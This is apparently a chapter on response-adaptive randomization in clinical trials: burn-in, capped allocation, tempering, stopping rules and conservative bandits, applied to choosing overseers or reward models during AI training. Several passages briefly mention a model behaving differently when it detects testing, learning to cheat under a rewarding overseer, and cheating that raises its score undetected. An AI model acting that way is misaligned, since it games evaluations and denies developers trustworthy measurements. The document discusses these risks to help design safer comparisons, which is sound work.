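Standard tests work for many adaptive methods if the trial is large enough. The main condition is that each arm's share of the patients settles at a value strictly between 0 and 1. For some methods that meet this condition, 50 to 100 patients are enough. Thompson sampling does not meet it, because it eventually assigns almost all patients to the better arm.

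Researchers can simulate thousands of trials in which the treatments are equal and raise the threshold for declaring a difference until only 5% of the trials cross it. This limits false positives only in the situations they simulated. They can also use a randomization test, which keeps each patient's outcome fixed and reruns the assignment rule thousands of times. If the treatments are equal, each patient would have had the same outcome on either one, so the reruns show how often the rule alone produces a gap as large as the one observed.

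The details of such a test can change its conclusion. *Resist the Temptation of Response-Adaptive Randomization* (Proschan and Evans, 2020) cites two P values for the first ECMO trial, where 11 babies survived on ECMO and one died on conventional treatment. The P value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the treatments were equal, is 0.051 if the test counts the 11-to-1 split as part of the evidence and 0.62 if it takes the split as given. If the treatments were equal, the baby who died would have died on either one. A death on ECMO would have moved the urn towards conventional treatment, making an 11-to-1 split unlikely. Given the split, it is therefore unsurprising that the death was on conventional treatment, which is why the second P value is so high.

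Bayesian calculations, like the earlier ones about the value of testing B, do not need this correction, because the assignment rule does not affect how each result should update our belief about an arm. Proschan and Evans accept this, although they oppose response-adaptive randomization. But a Bayesian calculation can still give a wrong answer if it assumes success rates are stable when they are not.

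### Lost power and lopsided trials

Power is the probability of detecting a difference that exists, and it falls as the variance of the measured gap between two arms rises. If the arms are equally noisy, that variance is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients in each arm. For 100 patients, the sum is 0.04 with an even split and 0.0625 with an 80:20 split, so the uneven trial would need about 156 patients to be as precise as the even one.

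In 2011 Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin published simulations in which a form of damped Thompson sampling had less power than equal randomization with the same number of patients. Donald Berry, a leading supporter of adaptive trials, argued in the same journal that year that the method was more ethical and especially attractive for trials with several arms. Korn and Freidlin then simulated a trial with four arms. According to Proschan and Evans, a slightly higher proportion of patients responded to treatment under adaptive assignment, but the trial needed more patients, so a larger number failed to respond.

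Robertson and colleagues object that Korn and Freidlin tested variants of only one method. In other simulations with three arms, a method designed to preserve power was two to four percentage points more likely than equal randomization to detect that the arms were not all the same. But this kind of method is sometimes worse than equal randomization at showing that a particular treatment works.

Robertson and colleagues also show that equal randomization does not always maximize power, even with two arms. For success-or-failure outcomes, power is highest when each arm's share of patients is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is its success rate. The most powerful trial gives 62.5% of patients the better treatment if the success rates are 10% and 50%, but the worse one if they are 50% and 90%, because outcomes vary most when the success rate is 50%. An even split would need only about 6%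 more patients in either example, though the difference grows when one success rate is very close to 0 or 100%. Similarly, if the effects of overseer B's batches have twice the standard deviation of A's, the most precise comparison gives B two-thirds of the batches.

Thall, Fox and Wathen raised a different objection, which is that an adaptive trial can send most of its patients to the worse treatment by chance. In their simulations of trials with up to 200 patients, Thompson sampling had up to a 43% chance of giving the worse treatment over 20 more patients than the better one. Robertson and colleagues ran their own simulations with more methods. In these, 200 patients received treatments with success rates of 25% and 35%:

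| Assignment method | Average number of extra patients on the better treatment | Chance that the worse treatment gets over 20 more patients | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each patient | 0 | 6.9% | 60 |
| Urn method from the first ECMO trial | 14 | 1.1% | 61 |
| Optimal ratio | 16 | less than 0.1% | 61 |
| Damped Thompson sampling | 74 | 8.5% | 64 |
| Thompson sampling | 95 | 13.7% | 65 |
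| Better treatment for everyone | 200 | 0% | 70 |

Thompson sampling goes wrong about twice as often as coin tosses, and when it does, the imbalance can be much larger. In the worst 2.5% of its trials, at least 191 of the 200 patients got the worse treatment, compared with at least 114 for coin tosses.

The risk of assigning many more patients to the worse treatment falls quickly as the trial gets larger or the treatments differ more. Under Thompson sampling, the chance that the worse treatment gets more patients than the better one, by over 10% of the trial's total, is 13.7% with 200 patients and 4.2% with 654. In a 200-patient trial where the better treatment succeeds more than about 40% of the time, coin tosses are more likely than any of the adaptive methods to produce such an imbalance. Large imbalances toward the worse treatment are therefore most likely when the treatments are similar,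 which is also when assigning a patient to the worse one does the least harm.

The table also shows that the safer adaptive methods helped fewer patients. The two that rarely went wrong produced only one more success per 200 patients than assignment by coin toss, whereas Thompson sampling produced five more.

### When a trend looks like a difference

Proschan and Evans illustrate the danger of time trends with an imaginary trial of 20 patients. The first ten have nine-to-one odds of receiving the new treatment, and the last ten have the same odds of receiving the control, so nearly everyone on the new treatment joins early and nearly everyone on the control joins late.

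Suppose the treatments are equally good, but recovery rates rise from 30% in the first half of the trial to 70% in the second because general care improves. If nine of the first ten patients and one of the last ten get the new treatment, its expected recovery rate is 34%, while the control's is 66% because most of its patients were treated after care improved.

Comparing the treatments separately within each half and averaging the two differences removes the false gap, but each half has nine patients on one treatment and only one on the other. The variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/9 + 1/1, compared with 1/5 + 1/5 for an even split, so it is about 2.8 times as large. The researchers would need about 56 patients to learn as much as they would from 20 with equal randomization.

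An adaptive trial can produce a similar pattern unintentionally. If A takes an early lead, more of the later patients get A. If results are also improving over time, A gets a larger share of the good results, so its lead grows and the odds of being assigned A rise further. This is how the forward-looking bandit in the earlier simulations reached a false-positive rate of almost 25%. If results are getting worse over time, the trend makes the leader look worse instead.

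A difference in the kinds of patients on each arm can cause the same problem. In I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial, 57% of patients on the drug neratinib had HER2-positive tumours, compared with 28% of the control group. Proschan and Evans present this imbalance as a danger of adaptive assignment, but at least part of it was probably intended, because the trial set its assignment odds separately for different tumour types. Whether or not the imbalance was intended, the overall averages would be misleading, so the researchers have to compare patients with the same type of tumour.

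Researchers can also deal with trends by including them in the statistical model, which works if they get the trend's shape right. They can instead use a randomization test, or keep the control group's share from falling too low. The first two methods usually reduce power. Villar, Bowden and Wason argued that trends are a serious concern only if success rates change by more than about 25% during a trial, and that researchers should ask how likely this is. Proschan and Evans think trends are likely in long trials and in epidemics, where the virus, the patients and the standard care can all change.

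### Whether to give up the method

Proschan and Evans conclude that researchers should avoid response-adaptive randomization. They acknowledge that milder versions reduce the problems, but ask why anyone would settle for that when equal randomization would eliminate them. Villar, Robertson and William Rosenberger published a reply, which Robertson and colleagues cite in the preprint of their review for the point that critics often condemn the whole family of methods for the faults of one, such as the urn design in the first ECMO trial.

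The 2023 version of the review advises researchers to decide how much they care about the patients in the trial compared with future patients before choosing a design, rather than recommending the method for every trial. For a common condition such as coronary artery disease, nearly all the patients who could benefit are outside the trial, so a reliable answer matters most. For a rare childhood cancer, a large share of those patients may be in the trial, so how they fare during it matters more.

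The two sides disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. Both accept that aggressive methods are more vulnerable to trends than milder ones. Robertson and colleagues are right that the worst results do not apply to every adaptive method. But in their own simulations the safest methods barely helped the patients, so the critics' question is a good one for an ordinary trial of two similar treatments. Adaptive assignment is more useful when the treatments may differ greatly, or when there are several and most may be useless.

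### What the E20 draft asks

Under the draft E20 guideline on adaptive trials, which the international council endorsed in June 2025, researchers may use response-adaptive randomization but should justify it. According to the text published by the FDA, they should fix the assignment rule in advance, explain how they will deal with time trends, control the probability of a Type I error, and produce estimates with little or no bias. They should also compare the design with alternatives, including non-adaptive ones.

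One approach in the draft is to change the odds only once or a few times, and to combine the results of the stages using weights chosen in advance. Suppose a trial has two equally weighted stages, and A leads by 1.0 standard errors in the first and 1.8 in the second. The combined result is (1.0 + 1.8)/√2 = 1.98, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. Because all patients within a stage had the same odds, a change between the stages cannot be mistaken for a difference between the treatments. The draft also mentions randomization tests but warns that a trial using them may have less power than one with fixed odds.

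The draft also requires someone independent of the company to handle the interim results and change the odds. If doctors can see that the odds have moved towards A, they can guess that A is ahead, and this may influence which patients they enrol.

The MRC Biostatistics Unit calls the draft ICH E20 guideline's section on response-adaptive randomization "unduly conservative". It objects that time trends can distort any adaptive trial, and that the draft leaves out methods designed to preserve power. It also argues that in very rare diseases, where doctors expect a large benefit, treating the trial's own patients well may matter more than an unbiased estimate. It adds that the reruns in a randomization test should keep track of the period in which each patient joined, because the test is otherwise likely to lose power. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch,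 2026) reports a broader complaint from drug companies, that the draft demands more justification for adaptive trials than for conventional ones.

### Comparing overseers while the model changes

A time trend is possible in a drug trial but almost certain in training, because training is supposed to change the model. Suppose overseers A and B are equally good, and each batch adds 1 point to the model's score in the first half of a 100-batch run and 0.5 points in the second half, when there is less left to learn. If A labels 40 of the first 50 batches and 10 of the last 50, and B labels the rest, A's batches add an average of 0.9 points and B's add 0.6. A looks 50% better than B only because it labeled more of the early batches.

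With other measures, the trend favours whichever overseer works later. Training loss, for example, usually falls as a model learns, so a bandit algorithm that grades overseers by their loss may give better grades to those it uses late in the run. BayesianRouter partly avoids this by comparing each pair's loss with the batch average, which largely cancels out any trend affecting the whole batch. LASeR uses one reward model for a whole batch, so it can't compare reward models at the same point in training.

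A developer can apply the same principle by dividing the run into short blocks, giving each overseer half the batches in every block, and comparing the overseers only within blocks. The developer should choose the prompts for each batch before deciding which overseer will label it, so that nobody can save the easy ones for a favoured overseer. The reference judge should not know which overseer labelled each batch.

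However, short blocks worsen carry-over, which is the effect of an earlier arm on results measured under a later one. Suppose each batch labelled by A adds 0.6 points at once and another 0.4 during the next batch, while each batch labelled by B adds 0.5 points at once and nothing later. A is then worth 1.0 points per batch, twice as much as B. But if the developer alternates between them, the model gains 0.6 points during each of A's batches and 0.9 during each of B's. Because A's delayed gains arrive during B's batches, B appears to be 50% better than A.

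Choosing the overseer by coin toss for each batch ranks A and B correctly, but A's measured lead is only 0.1 points instead of 0.5. If A and B instead alternate in blocks of ten consecutive batches, A averages 0.96 points per batch and B averages 0.54, a lead of 0.42. Ignoring the first batch of each block gives the correct figures. The developer needs a block length that is long compared with the carry-over but short compared with the trend, and there may be no such length.

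Longer blocks also leave fewer comparisons. A run with ten blocks, five for each overseer, has 252 possible orders, so a randomization test can produce a P value as low as 1 in 252. A run with four blocks, two for each overseer, has only six possible orders, so the P value could not fall below 1 in 6 even if A won as clearly as possible. Treating the 100 batches as 100 separate patients would give a much smaller P value, but the batches aren't independent because they all change the same model.

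Ignoring a few batches will not help if an overseer's effect never fades, as with the lasting harm described earlier. The cleanest remedy for both trends and carry-over is to train separate copies from the same starting point, one with each overseer. The copies go through the same stages of training, and neither is affected by the other's overseer.

None of these remedies fixes a poor outcome measure. The measure also becomes less reliable if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently than usual.

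### When a false positive matters

As with the break-even treatments discussed earlier, a developer who only has to choose an overseer usually loses nothing by a Type I error (concluding that one overseer is better when the two are equally good), if switching has no downside. The serious mistake is choosing a much worse overseer.

Insisting on statistical significance can make that mistake more likely. Suppose B is better than A, and its true lead equals the standard error of the measured gap. A developer who picks whichever overseer did better in the test will choose B 84% of the time. One who keeps A unless B's measured lead is at least 1.96 standard errors will choose B only 17% of the time. The stricter rule makes sense if the developer already has good reason to prefer A, but they can include that reason directly in the calculation, as in the earlier examples.

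The 5% limit matters more when other people will rely on the result. A regulator has to protect patients from paying for a useless drug and risking its side effects, and the company presenting the evidence wants the drug approved. A developer who publishes that B is better, or makes B the standard for many later models, has a similar responsibility. Repeated testing also makes a false discovery more likely. If a laboratory compares 20 new overseers with its current one in independent tests, and all are equally good, a 5% error rate gives about a 64% chance of at least one false discovery. With the 15% rate that damped Thompson sampling almost reached under a time trend, the chance is 96%.

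A false positive can also do harm when the overseers are equal on the measured score but differ in ways it doesn't capture. Suppose B occasionally rewards dangerous answers, and the developer accepts this because B seems to produce a more capable model. If the gain in capability is due to chance, the developer has accepted the danger without any benefit. The evidence for a benefit should be stronger when the developer would accept a serious risk to get it.

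Time trends and carry-over matter whether the developer wants to prove that one overseer is better or only to choose well. They can reverse the ranking of A and B, and collecting more data in the same way would not correct the error. A developer with a limited testing budget should therefore usually spend it on comparing the overseers under the same conditions before worrying about whether the false-positive rate is 5% or 9%.

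## Burn-in, capped allocation and other compromises

Equal randomization gives a clean comparison of two overseers, but the worse one labels half the batches. Thompson sampling soon stops using one overseer, and a few chance results early in the run can determine which one it drops. Several rules compromise between these two methods. Some delay the first change in the odds of assigning a batch to each overseer or limit how far those odds can move, and others limit the experiment's total loss.

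### Burn-in

A burn-in of equal assignment keeps chance early results from skewing later assignments, but the worse arm gets half the assignments while the burn-in lasts. *Informed Burn-In Decisions in RAR* (Pin, Baas and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which 88% of response-adaptive trials had a burn-in, and adds that researchers often give no reason for the length they choose.

Tang, Baas and colleagues (2026), in *A burn-in(g) question*, calculated the effects of every possible burn-in length in two-arm trials of up to 240 patients that then used Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling's assignment odds depend only on the number of successes and failures on each arm, so a computer can follow every combination of these counts to the end of the trial and add up the exact probabilities without simulations.

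They first used a common kind of test, with its threshold set to give 5% false positives if both treatments succeed half the time. At other success rates the test can do much worse, because early luck still affects how much data each arm gets. The preprint by Tang and colleagues gives the highest rate of Type I errors at any success rate:

| Share of the trial in burn-in | 60 patients | 240 patients |
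|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 13.3% |
| 10% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| 30% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| 60% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| 100% (equal randomization) | 4.7% | 5.7% |

A longer burn-in removes most of the excess, but the rate stays slightly above 5% even with a burn-in of 60%. With no burn-in and 60 patients, the highest rates occurred when both treatments succeeded more than 90% of the time. Thompson sampling tends to switch arms after a failure, which keeps the groups balanced. When failures are rare, it tends to stay with the arm that started well and learns little about the other. A developer whose reference judge approves nearly every batch would have the same problem.

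For exploratory trials, Tang and colleagues suggest a burn-in of about half the trial, split equally between the two arms. If the Type I error rate must not exceed 5%, they recommend an exact test, which accounts for the assignment rule and stays within that limit for any burn-in. One version compares the result only with other possible trials that have the same total number of successes. With 240 patients, its average power was highest at a burn-in of about 100 per arm, slightly fewer than the 120 per arm under equal randomization throughout.

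The share of patients on the better treatment peaks at a much shorter burn-in. With 60 patients and a ten-point difference in success rates, the best burn-in was one patient per arm. So even a developer who cares only about performance during the run should usually try each overseer at least once before letting the allocation odds change.

A burn-in that gives each overseer a quarter of the batches is probably too long for a developer who only has to choose between them. In the earlier example based on Colton's model, with 1,000 batches and no initial preference, the best plan tested each overseer on about 63 batches and had an expected loss of about 210 points. Testing each on 250 batches would double that loss to about 420, because the extra batches would mostly confirm what the developer already knew. Good labelled data can shorten the burn-in further, just as BayesianRouter's offline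 stage shortens its exploration.

### Redesigning the ARREST trial

The ARREST trial tested ECMO on adults whose hearts had stopped outside hospital and had not responded to standard treatment. It could enrol up to 150 patients, in groups of 30. The first group was a burn-in, with 15 patients on each arm. After that, the chance of receiving either treatment could move between 25% and 75%. The researchers would stop the trial if the probability that one treatment was better rose above 98.6%.

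ARREST stopped after its first group of patients, when the probability that ECMO was better was 98.61%. The randomization odds never changed, so patients benefited from the trial's stopping rule and not from its adaptive randomization.

Tang and colleagues recalculated the design with burn-ins of 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 patients per arm, assuming that 12% of patients would survive with standard treatment and 37% with ECMO. Longer burn-ins raised the power and reduced the share of patients getting the better treatment. (For this purpose, they assumed that after an early stop the remaining patients would all get the winner.)

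The original researchers had set the stopping threshold to limit Type I errors to 5% if 12% of patients survived on either treatment. When Tang and colleagues considered survival rates from 2% to 22%, thresholds set this way led to more than 5% Type I errors at some survival rates, unless the burn-in took up the whole trial. A stricter, exact threshold with 30 patients per arm in the burn-in kept the error below 5% and had similar power to the original design, but fewer patients got the better treatment. With the original 15 per arm, the exact threshold reduced power to below 80% in some scenarios. The exact threshold therefore works better with a longer burn-in.

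### A formula for the length

Pin and colleagues propose a formula for the number of patients per arm in the burn-in:

b = ½ × 1,000n/(n + 1,000) × (r + e)^δ.

Here n is the size of the trial. The second factor grows more slowly than n, so the burn-in takes up a smaller share of patients in larger trials. The quantity r measures how fast the method moves away from an even split, and e measures how far its final split tends to overshoot the target or favour the wrong arm. Both come from simulating the method. The exponent δ is the expected difference between the two success rates, p₀ and p₁, divided by √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)). Because r + e is normally below 1, a small δ brings the last factor close to 1, which makes the burn-in longer when the difference is hard to detect.

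For a version of ARREST with 86 patients, δ is 0.43 and the second factor is 79. Thompson sampling has an r + e of about 0.22, so b is ½ × 79 × 0.22^0.43, which rounds down to 20 patients per arm.

In Pin and colleagues' simulations, a burn-in of this length was not enough for Thompson sampling. The standard Wald test, which estimates each arm's noise separately, gave false positives 14% of the time, down from 21% with a burn-in of two patients per arm. The score test, which pools the two arms to estimate the noise, gave false positives only 2.7% of the time, but its power was 66%, compared with 80% under equal randomization. The formula worked better for the urn method from the first ECMO trial. With a burn-in of 18 patients per arm, both tests had error rates and power close to those of equal randomization, and 56% of patients got the better treatment.

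Pin and colleagues also report that their formula usually beats a fixed burn-in of a third of the trial per arm when researchers use the score test. I doubt this comparison because the paper seems to list the score and Wald tests in the wrong order for the longer burn-in. In their second example, a trial of 360 patients, lengthening the burn-in for Thompson sampling from the formula's 98 patients per arm to 120 appears to cut the score test's power from 81% to 71% and raise the Wald test's from 56% to 83%. Several other methods show the same abrupt shift. If the order is wrong, the longer burn-in had slightly more power with the score test, and the formula's advantage was that more patients got the better treatment.

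The paper's suggestion to recheck the length of the burn-in is useful whatever formula a developer starts with. When the planned burn-in ends, researchers re-estimate the difference between the arms and extend the burn-in if the difference looks smaller than expected.

### Two kinds of cap

Capped allocation can mean giving every arm a minimum share, so that results keep arriving from each and the arms can still be compared. It can also mean setting a maximum share for the arm that researchers suspect is worse, to protect the people it might harm.

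Suppose a developer has 1,000 batches. It gives overseers A and B 50 each as a burn-in, then lets the odds adapt, with a minimum share of 10% for each overseer. If B does badly, it still gets about 90 of the remaining 900 batches, or about 140 in total. The table compares this schedule with two others, using the earlier assumptions that B is expected to be 1 point worse per batch and that the noise per batch has a standard deviation of 10 points.

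| Schedule | Batches for B | Expected loss | Typical error in the measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal assignment throughout | 500 | 500 points | 0.63 points |
| Burn-in of 50 each, then 10% for B | about 140 | 140 points | 0.91 points |
| Burn-in of 50 each, then only A | 50 | 50 points | 1.45 points |

Compared with equal assignment, the 10% minimum gives up less than a third as many points, and its error is less than 50% larger. It also lets the developer notice if B becomes more useful later in training. But B's last few batches cannot improve later choices in the same run, so the developer should drop the minimum near the end unless the result will help with another model.

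The same rule offers little protection from B. If B looks better after the burn-in, perhaps because it rewards cheating that the test does not detect, it can label about 860 of the 1,000 batches. A developer worried about harm needs to cap B's share, which might mean 10% of batches at most, however good its results look.

The maximum causes a large loss if B is better. Suppose B adds 1 point more per batch than A, and the developer has learned this by the end of the burn-in. Limiting B to 10% of the remaining 900 batches then loses 810 points. The developer should therefore decide in advance what evidence would justify removing the maximum, such as a clean result from a separate safety test.

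For rare but severe harm, the maximum should be a fixed number of batches instead of a share, since 10% of a very long run is still a lot of exposure. At the earlier 1 in 1,000 chance of irreparable harm per use, limiting B to 50 batches instead of 1,000 would cut the risk from 63% to 5%. If the largest safe number is too small to show which overseer is better, the test is not worth running, because it would expose people to harm without answering the question.

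A minimum share is usually a lower limit on the probability that a random draw picks an arm. Some algorithms, such as LASeR's LinUCB, do not choose at random, so they have no such probability to limit. *Implementing response-adaptive designs when responses are missing* proposes a substitute called truncation. If an arm's share of all assignments so far falls below 10%, the next patient gets that arm. In the earlier example of lock-in, this rule would have brought the better reward model back into use.

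### Tempered allocation

Another compromise makes the odds respond less strongly to the evidence. If p is the probability that A is better, tempered allocation replaces Thompson sampling's p with

pᶜ / (pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ),

where c is usually between 0 and 1. At c = 0 the split is even, and at c = 1 the rule is Thompson sampling. With c = ½ and a 90% probability that A is better, B gets 25% of assignments instead of 10%.

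Peter Thall and Kyle Wathen proposed letting c rise during the trial, from 0 at the start to ½ at the end. The damped Thompson sampling in the earlier simulations uses this rule. If A stayed 90% likely to be better throughout a run of 1,000 batches, B's chance of labelling the next batch would be 47% after 100 batches, 37% after 500 and 25% at the end. The rule keeps the allocation close to equal while evidence is scarce, much like a burn-in that ends gradually.

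*A historical note* (2026) reproduces an unpublished letter that calls the rule "simply an ad hoc procedure". It is hard to derive c from the developer's goals, and a low value can remove most of the benefit of adapting. In simulations for *Adaptive treatment allocation and selection in multi-arm clinical trials* (2022), Thompson's rule with c = ¼ performed statistically much like a symmetric design.

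Tempering does not guarantee either arm a minimum share. With c = ½, an arm that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being better gets about 1% of assignments. That share may be sensible if the probability is right, but a time trend or a biased reference judge can make the probability badly wrong.

### Several candidates and a protected control

When a developer compares the current overseer with several new ones, the current overseer is the control, and every comparison depends on having enough results from it. An adaptive rule can easily assign it too few cases, because the rule shifts cases away from any overseer that does worse than the best candidate, even if that overseer is the control.

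*A simulation study of outcome adaptive randomization in multi-arm clinical trials* (Wathen and Thall, 2017) models this problem with a control and four new treatments. All the designs began with ten patients on each arm and had a 5% chance of selecting any new treatment if none was better than the control. In the table, one new treatment succeeds 40% of the time and the other arms 20%, and the trial has up to 250 patients.

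| Assignment after the burn-in | Chance of selecting the better treatment | Average patients on it | Average patients on the control | Control patients in an unlucky trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 44% | 152 | 23 | 10 |
| Tempered, c = ½ | 46% | 123 | 34 | 11 |
| Tempered, c rising to ½ | 48% | 132 | 31 | 12 |
| Thompson sampling with limits of 10% and 90% | 67% | 127 | 35 | 23 |
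| Equal randomization | 66% | 70 | 72 | 37 |

(An unlucky trial here is one in the lowest 2.5% for the size of its control group.)

The limits made a large difference. Thompson sampling with limits selected the better treatment as often as equal randomization did, and gave it to 57 more patients on average. Tempering with c = ½ assigned almost the same number of patients to control on average, but was much worse at selecting the better treatment. The last column suggests that this is because only the limits kept the control group from staying almost as small as it was at the end of the burn-in.

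Equal randomization did better when the treatments were closer together. With a control at 20% and new treatments at 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%, it selected the best one 66% of the time, compared with 61% for Thompson sampling with limits. The other three methods selected it 40% to 45% of the time. With five arms, a 10% limit is also not exactly 10%, because the shares have to add up to one. If one arm is nearly certain to be best, it gets about 69% of patients and the others get just under 8% each.

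Wathen and Thall also warn against leaving out the control. In the trials with evenly spaced success rates, designs without one selected the best treatment only 19% to 26% of the time. Part of this drop occurs because the best treatment then has to beat a rival only five points behind, which is harder than showing a large improvement over a control that is 20 points worse, and a trial with a control can select more than one treatment. A developer will often need to know only whether any candidate is clearly better than the overseer now in use, which is the easier question.

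One way to protect the control is to fix its share of the allocation and adapt the odds only among the candidates. *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials* (2025), a practical guide, suggests that this may be the better choice when a trial has more than two arms and a common control, and that the control's share should be relatively high. For two arms, it favours fixed odds or tightly restricted adaptation.

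The control should get a larger share because its results count in every comparison. With four candidates and equal noise, the most precise fixed design gives the control twice as many batches as each candidate. With 600 batches, that is 200 for the control and 100 for each candidate. The variance of each comparison is then proportional to 1/200 + 1/100, or 0.015, compared with 0.0167 if all five get 120. This is only a 10% reduction, so avoiding too small a share for the control matters more than finding the ideal one. In training, a fixed share for A in every part of the run also lets the developer compare each candidate with A at the same stage.

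### Early stopping

An early-stopping rule ends a trial, or drops one arm, when the results meet a condition set in advance. Combined with equal randomization, it can stop patients from getting a bad treatment while keeping the odds equal among the remaining arms. Wathen and Thall's designs dropped a new treatment if there was less than a 1% chance that it beat the control by 20 points. When one treatment was better and three were useless, the rule with equal randomization had a 78% chance of dropping each useless treatment and an 8% chance of dropping the better one. With Thompson sampling, the chance of dropping each useless treatment fell to 40%, because too few patients were assigned to it or the control for the rule to take effect.

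Stopping rules also change which of the other compromises works best. Cook (2007), in *Comparing Methods of Tuning Adaptively Randomized Trials*, simulated two-arm trials of up to 80 patients. Without early stopping, tempering put the most patients on the better arm for a given level of power. When trials could stop at a 95% probability that one arm was better, limits on the odds did about as well as tempering, and a burn-in did worse. Cook also found signs that a small minimum share could give less power than no minimum, so a developer should simulate a limit before relying on it.

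Du, Cook and Lee (2018), in *Comparing three regularization methods to avoid extreme allocation probability*, tuned tempering, allocation limits and a burn-in to have equal power. Without early stopping, tempering generally put the largest share of patients on the better arm, but its results varied the most from trial to trial, and the burn-in's varied the least. With early stopping, the methods performed more alike. Tempering and limits still put a larger share on the better arm, but the burn-in needed fewer patients, which can make up for its lower share if everyone after the trial gets the winning treatment. A developer with a single training run also has reason to prefer the method with the most predictable results.

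Nankivell (2023) simulated 20 designs in *The Relative Ethicalness of Clinical Trial Designs* and argues that researchers need a good reason to use a design if another has both more power and more benefit for patients. Equal randomization had less of both than drop-the-loser, an urn method that removes a treatment's ball after each failure and occasionally adds a ball for every treatment. But a commenter, Joshua Blake, pointed out that such comparisons leave out delayed results and changes over time, and Nankivell accepted that practical exceptions matter a great deal. Both problems are worse in training than in most trials.

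The more often researchers check whether to stop a trial, the more likely they are to mistake luck for a real difference. Checking five times at even intervals, using an ordinary 5% test each time, gives about a 14% chance of a false positive. Trials that stop early also tend to exaggerate the winner's lead, because many of them stop after a lucky run of results.

A developer also needs a separate stopping rule for harm. If B's batches make the model cheat, the developer should end the comparison early, even if B is ahead on every other measure. A model can learn to cheat quickly, as Jose and Stastny's did, so a developer who checks for cheating only after B's fiftieth batch could miss the start of the damage.

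### Conservative bandits

The rules so far limit each arm's share of the assignments but not the total loss. In *Conservative Bandits* (2016), Yifan Wu, Roshan Shariff and colleagues proposed a limit on total loss for a company that wants to try new strategies without letting its revenue fall far below what its current strategy earns. With high probability, total performance must stay above a fraction 1 − α of what the current strategy, the baseline, would have produced by then, at every point in the run.

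The algorithm picks an arm much as LinUCB does, with a bonus for uncertainty. It then checks whether total reward would stay above the limit if that arm did as badly as the evidence allows. If not, it uses the baseline for that round. Each baseline round widens the margin above the limit, which can allow more exploration later.

Suppose A is the baseline, with a known gain of 1 point per batch, and α is 10%. Before the developer knows anything about B, they have to allow for the possibility that a batch it labels adds nothing. B can therefore label one batch after every nine labeled by A, because nine points is exactly 90% of what A would have gained in ten batches. Once the results show that B adds at least 0.5 points per batch, it can label one in five, and at 0.8 points it can label half. If B is sure to add at least 0.9 points, the limit no longer restricts its use.

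The safety limit slows learning. Wu, Shariff and colleagues prove that it adds regret roughly in proportion to 1/α, so halving the permitted loss roughly doubles the extra regret. The extra regret grows only logarithmically with the length of the run, so the limit matters less over a long horizon. They also cover the case where the algorithm has to estimate the baseline's reward while it runs, which requires more caution at the start.

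The method suits a website better than a training run. An established page's revenue may stay fairly steady, but A's contribution to a model changes as the model learns. Suppose, as in the earlier time-trend example, that A adds 1 point per batch in the first half of a 100-batch run and 0.5 points in the second. A developer who assumes 1 point throughout will require at least 90 points by the end, although A alone would produce only 75. The rule will then forbid B even if B is the better overseer. If the developer instead assumes 0.5 points throughout, using B could lose half the possible gain in the first half of the run without breaking the limit.

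Training a second copy of the model only on A's labels would reveal the true baseline. But a developer who has the resources to train that copy could usually train it on B's labels instead and keep B out of the main run.

### When harm does not add up

A conservative bandit can fail even with a perfectly measured baseline, because it lets gains from good batches offset losses from bad ones. After 500 batches with A, the reserve in the example is large enough to allow 55 batches in a row that add nothing. If B taught the model to cheat during those batches, the earlier gains would not remove that behavior. If the cheating also raised the model's score, the reserve would grow and the algorithm would use B more. The developer needs a limit on the harm itself, measured separately from the score.

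Persistent harm also affects the choice between a burn-in and a minimum share. A minimum share spreads B's batches through the whole run, which helps with time trends but may leave more hidden damage than a burn-in's single block, as Dubiński and colleagues' results tentatively suggested. A burn-in is also easier to undo, because the developer can test the model straight after it and lose little other training by rolling back.

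However, that block measures B at only one stage of training. Tang and colleagues note that results from a burn-in may not represent later ones if there is a strong time trend, and that limits on the odds or tempering may then be more suitable. A developer who fears lasting harm cannot easily take that advice, but could run several short blocks on temporary copies of the model, saved at different stages, and discard each copy after testing it. This needs more computing time than a single block but much less than a second full run.

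A fixed maximum number of batches for B is the easiest limit to apply, because the developer can enforce it without a baseline, an estimate of which overseer is ahead, or a reliable score. But they need some idea of how quickly B could do damage to choose the number. If a few batches might be enough to do damage, B should label only for temporary copies of the model, or only alongside A without its labels being used in training.
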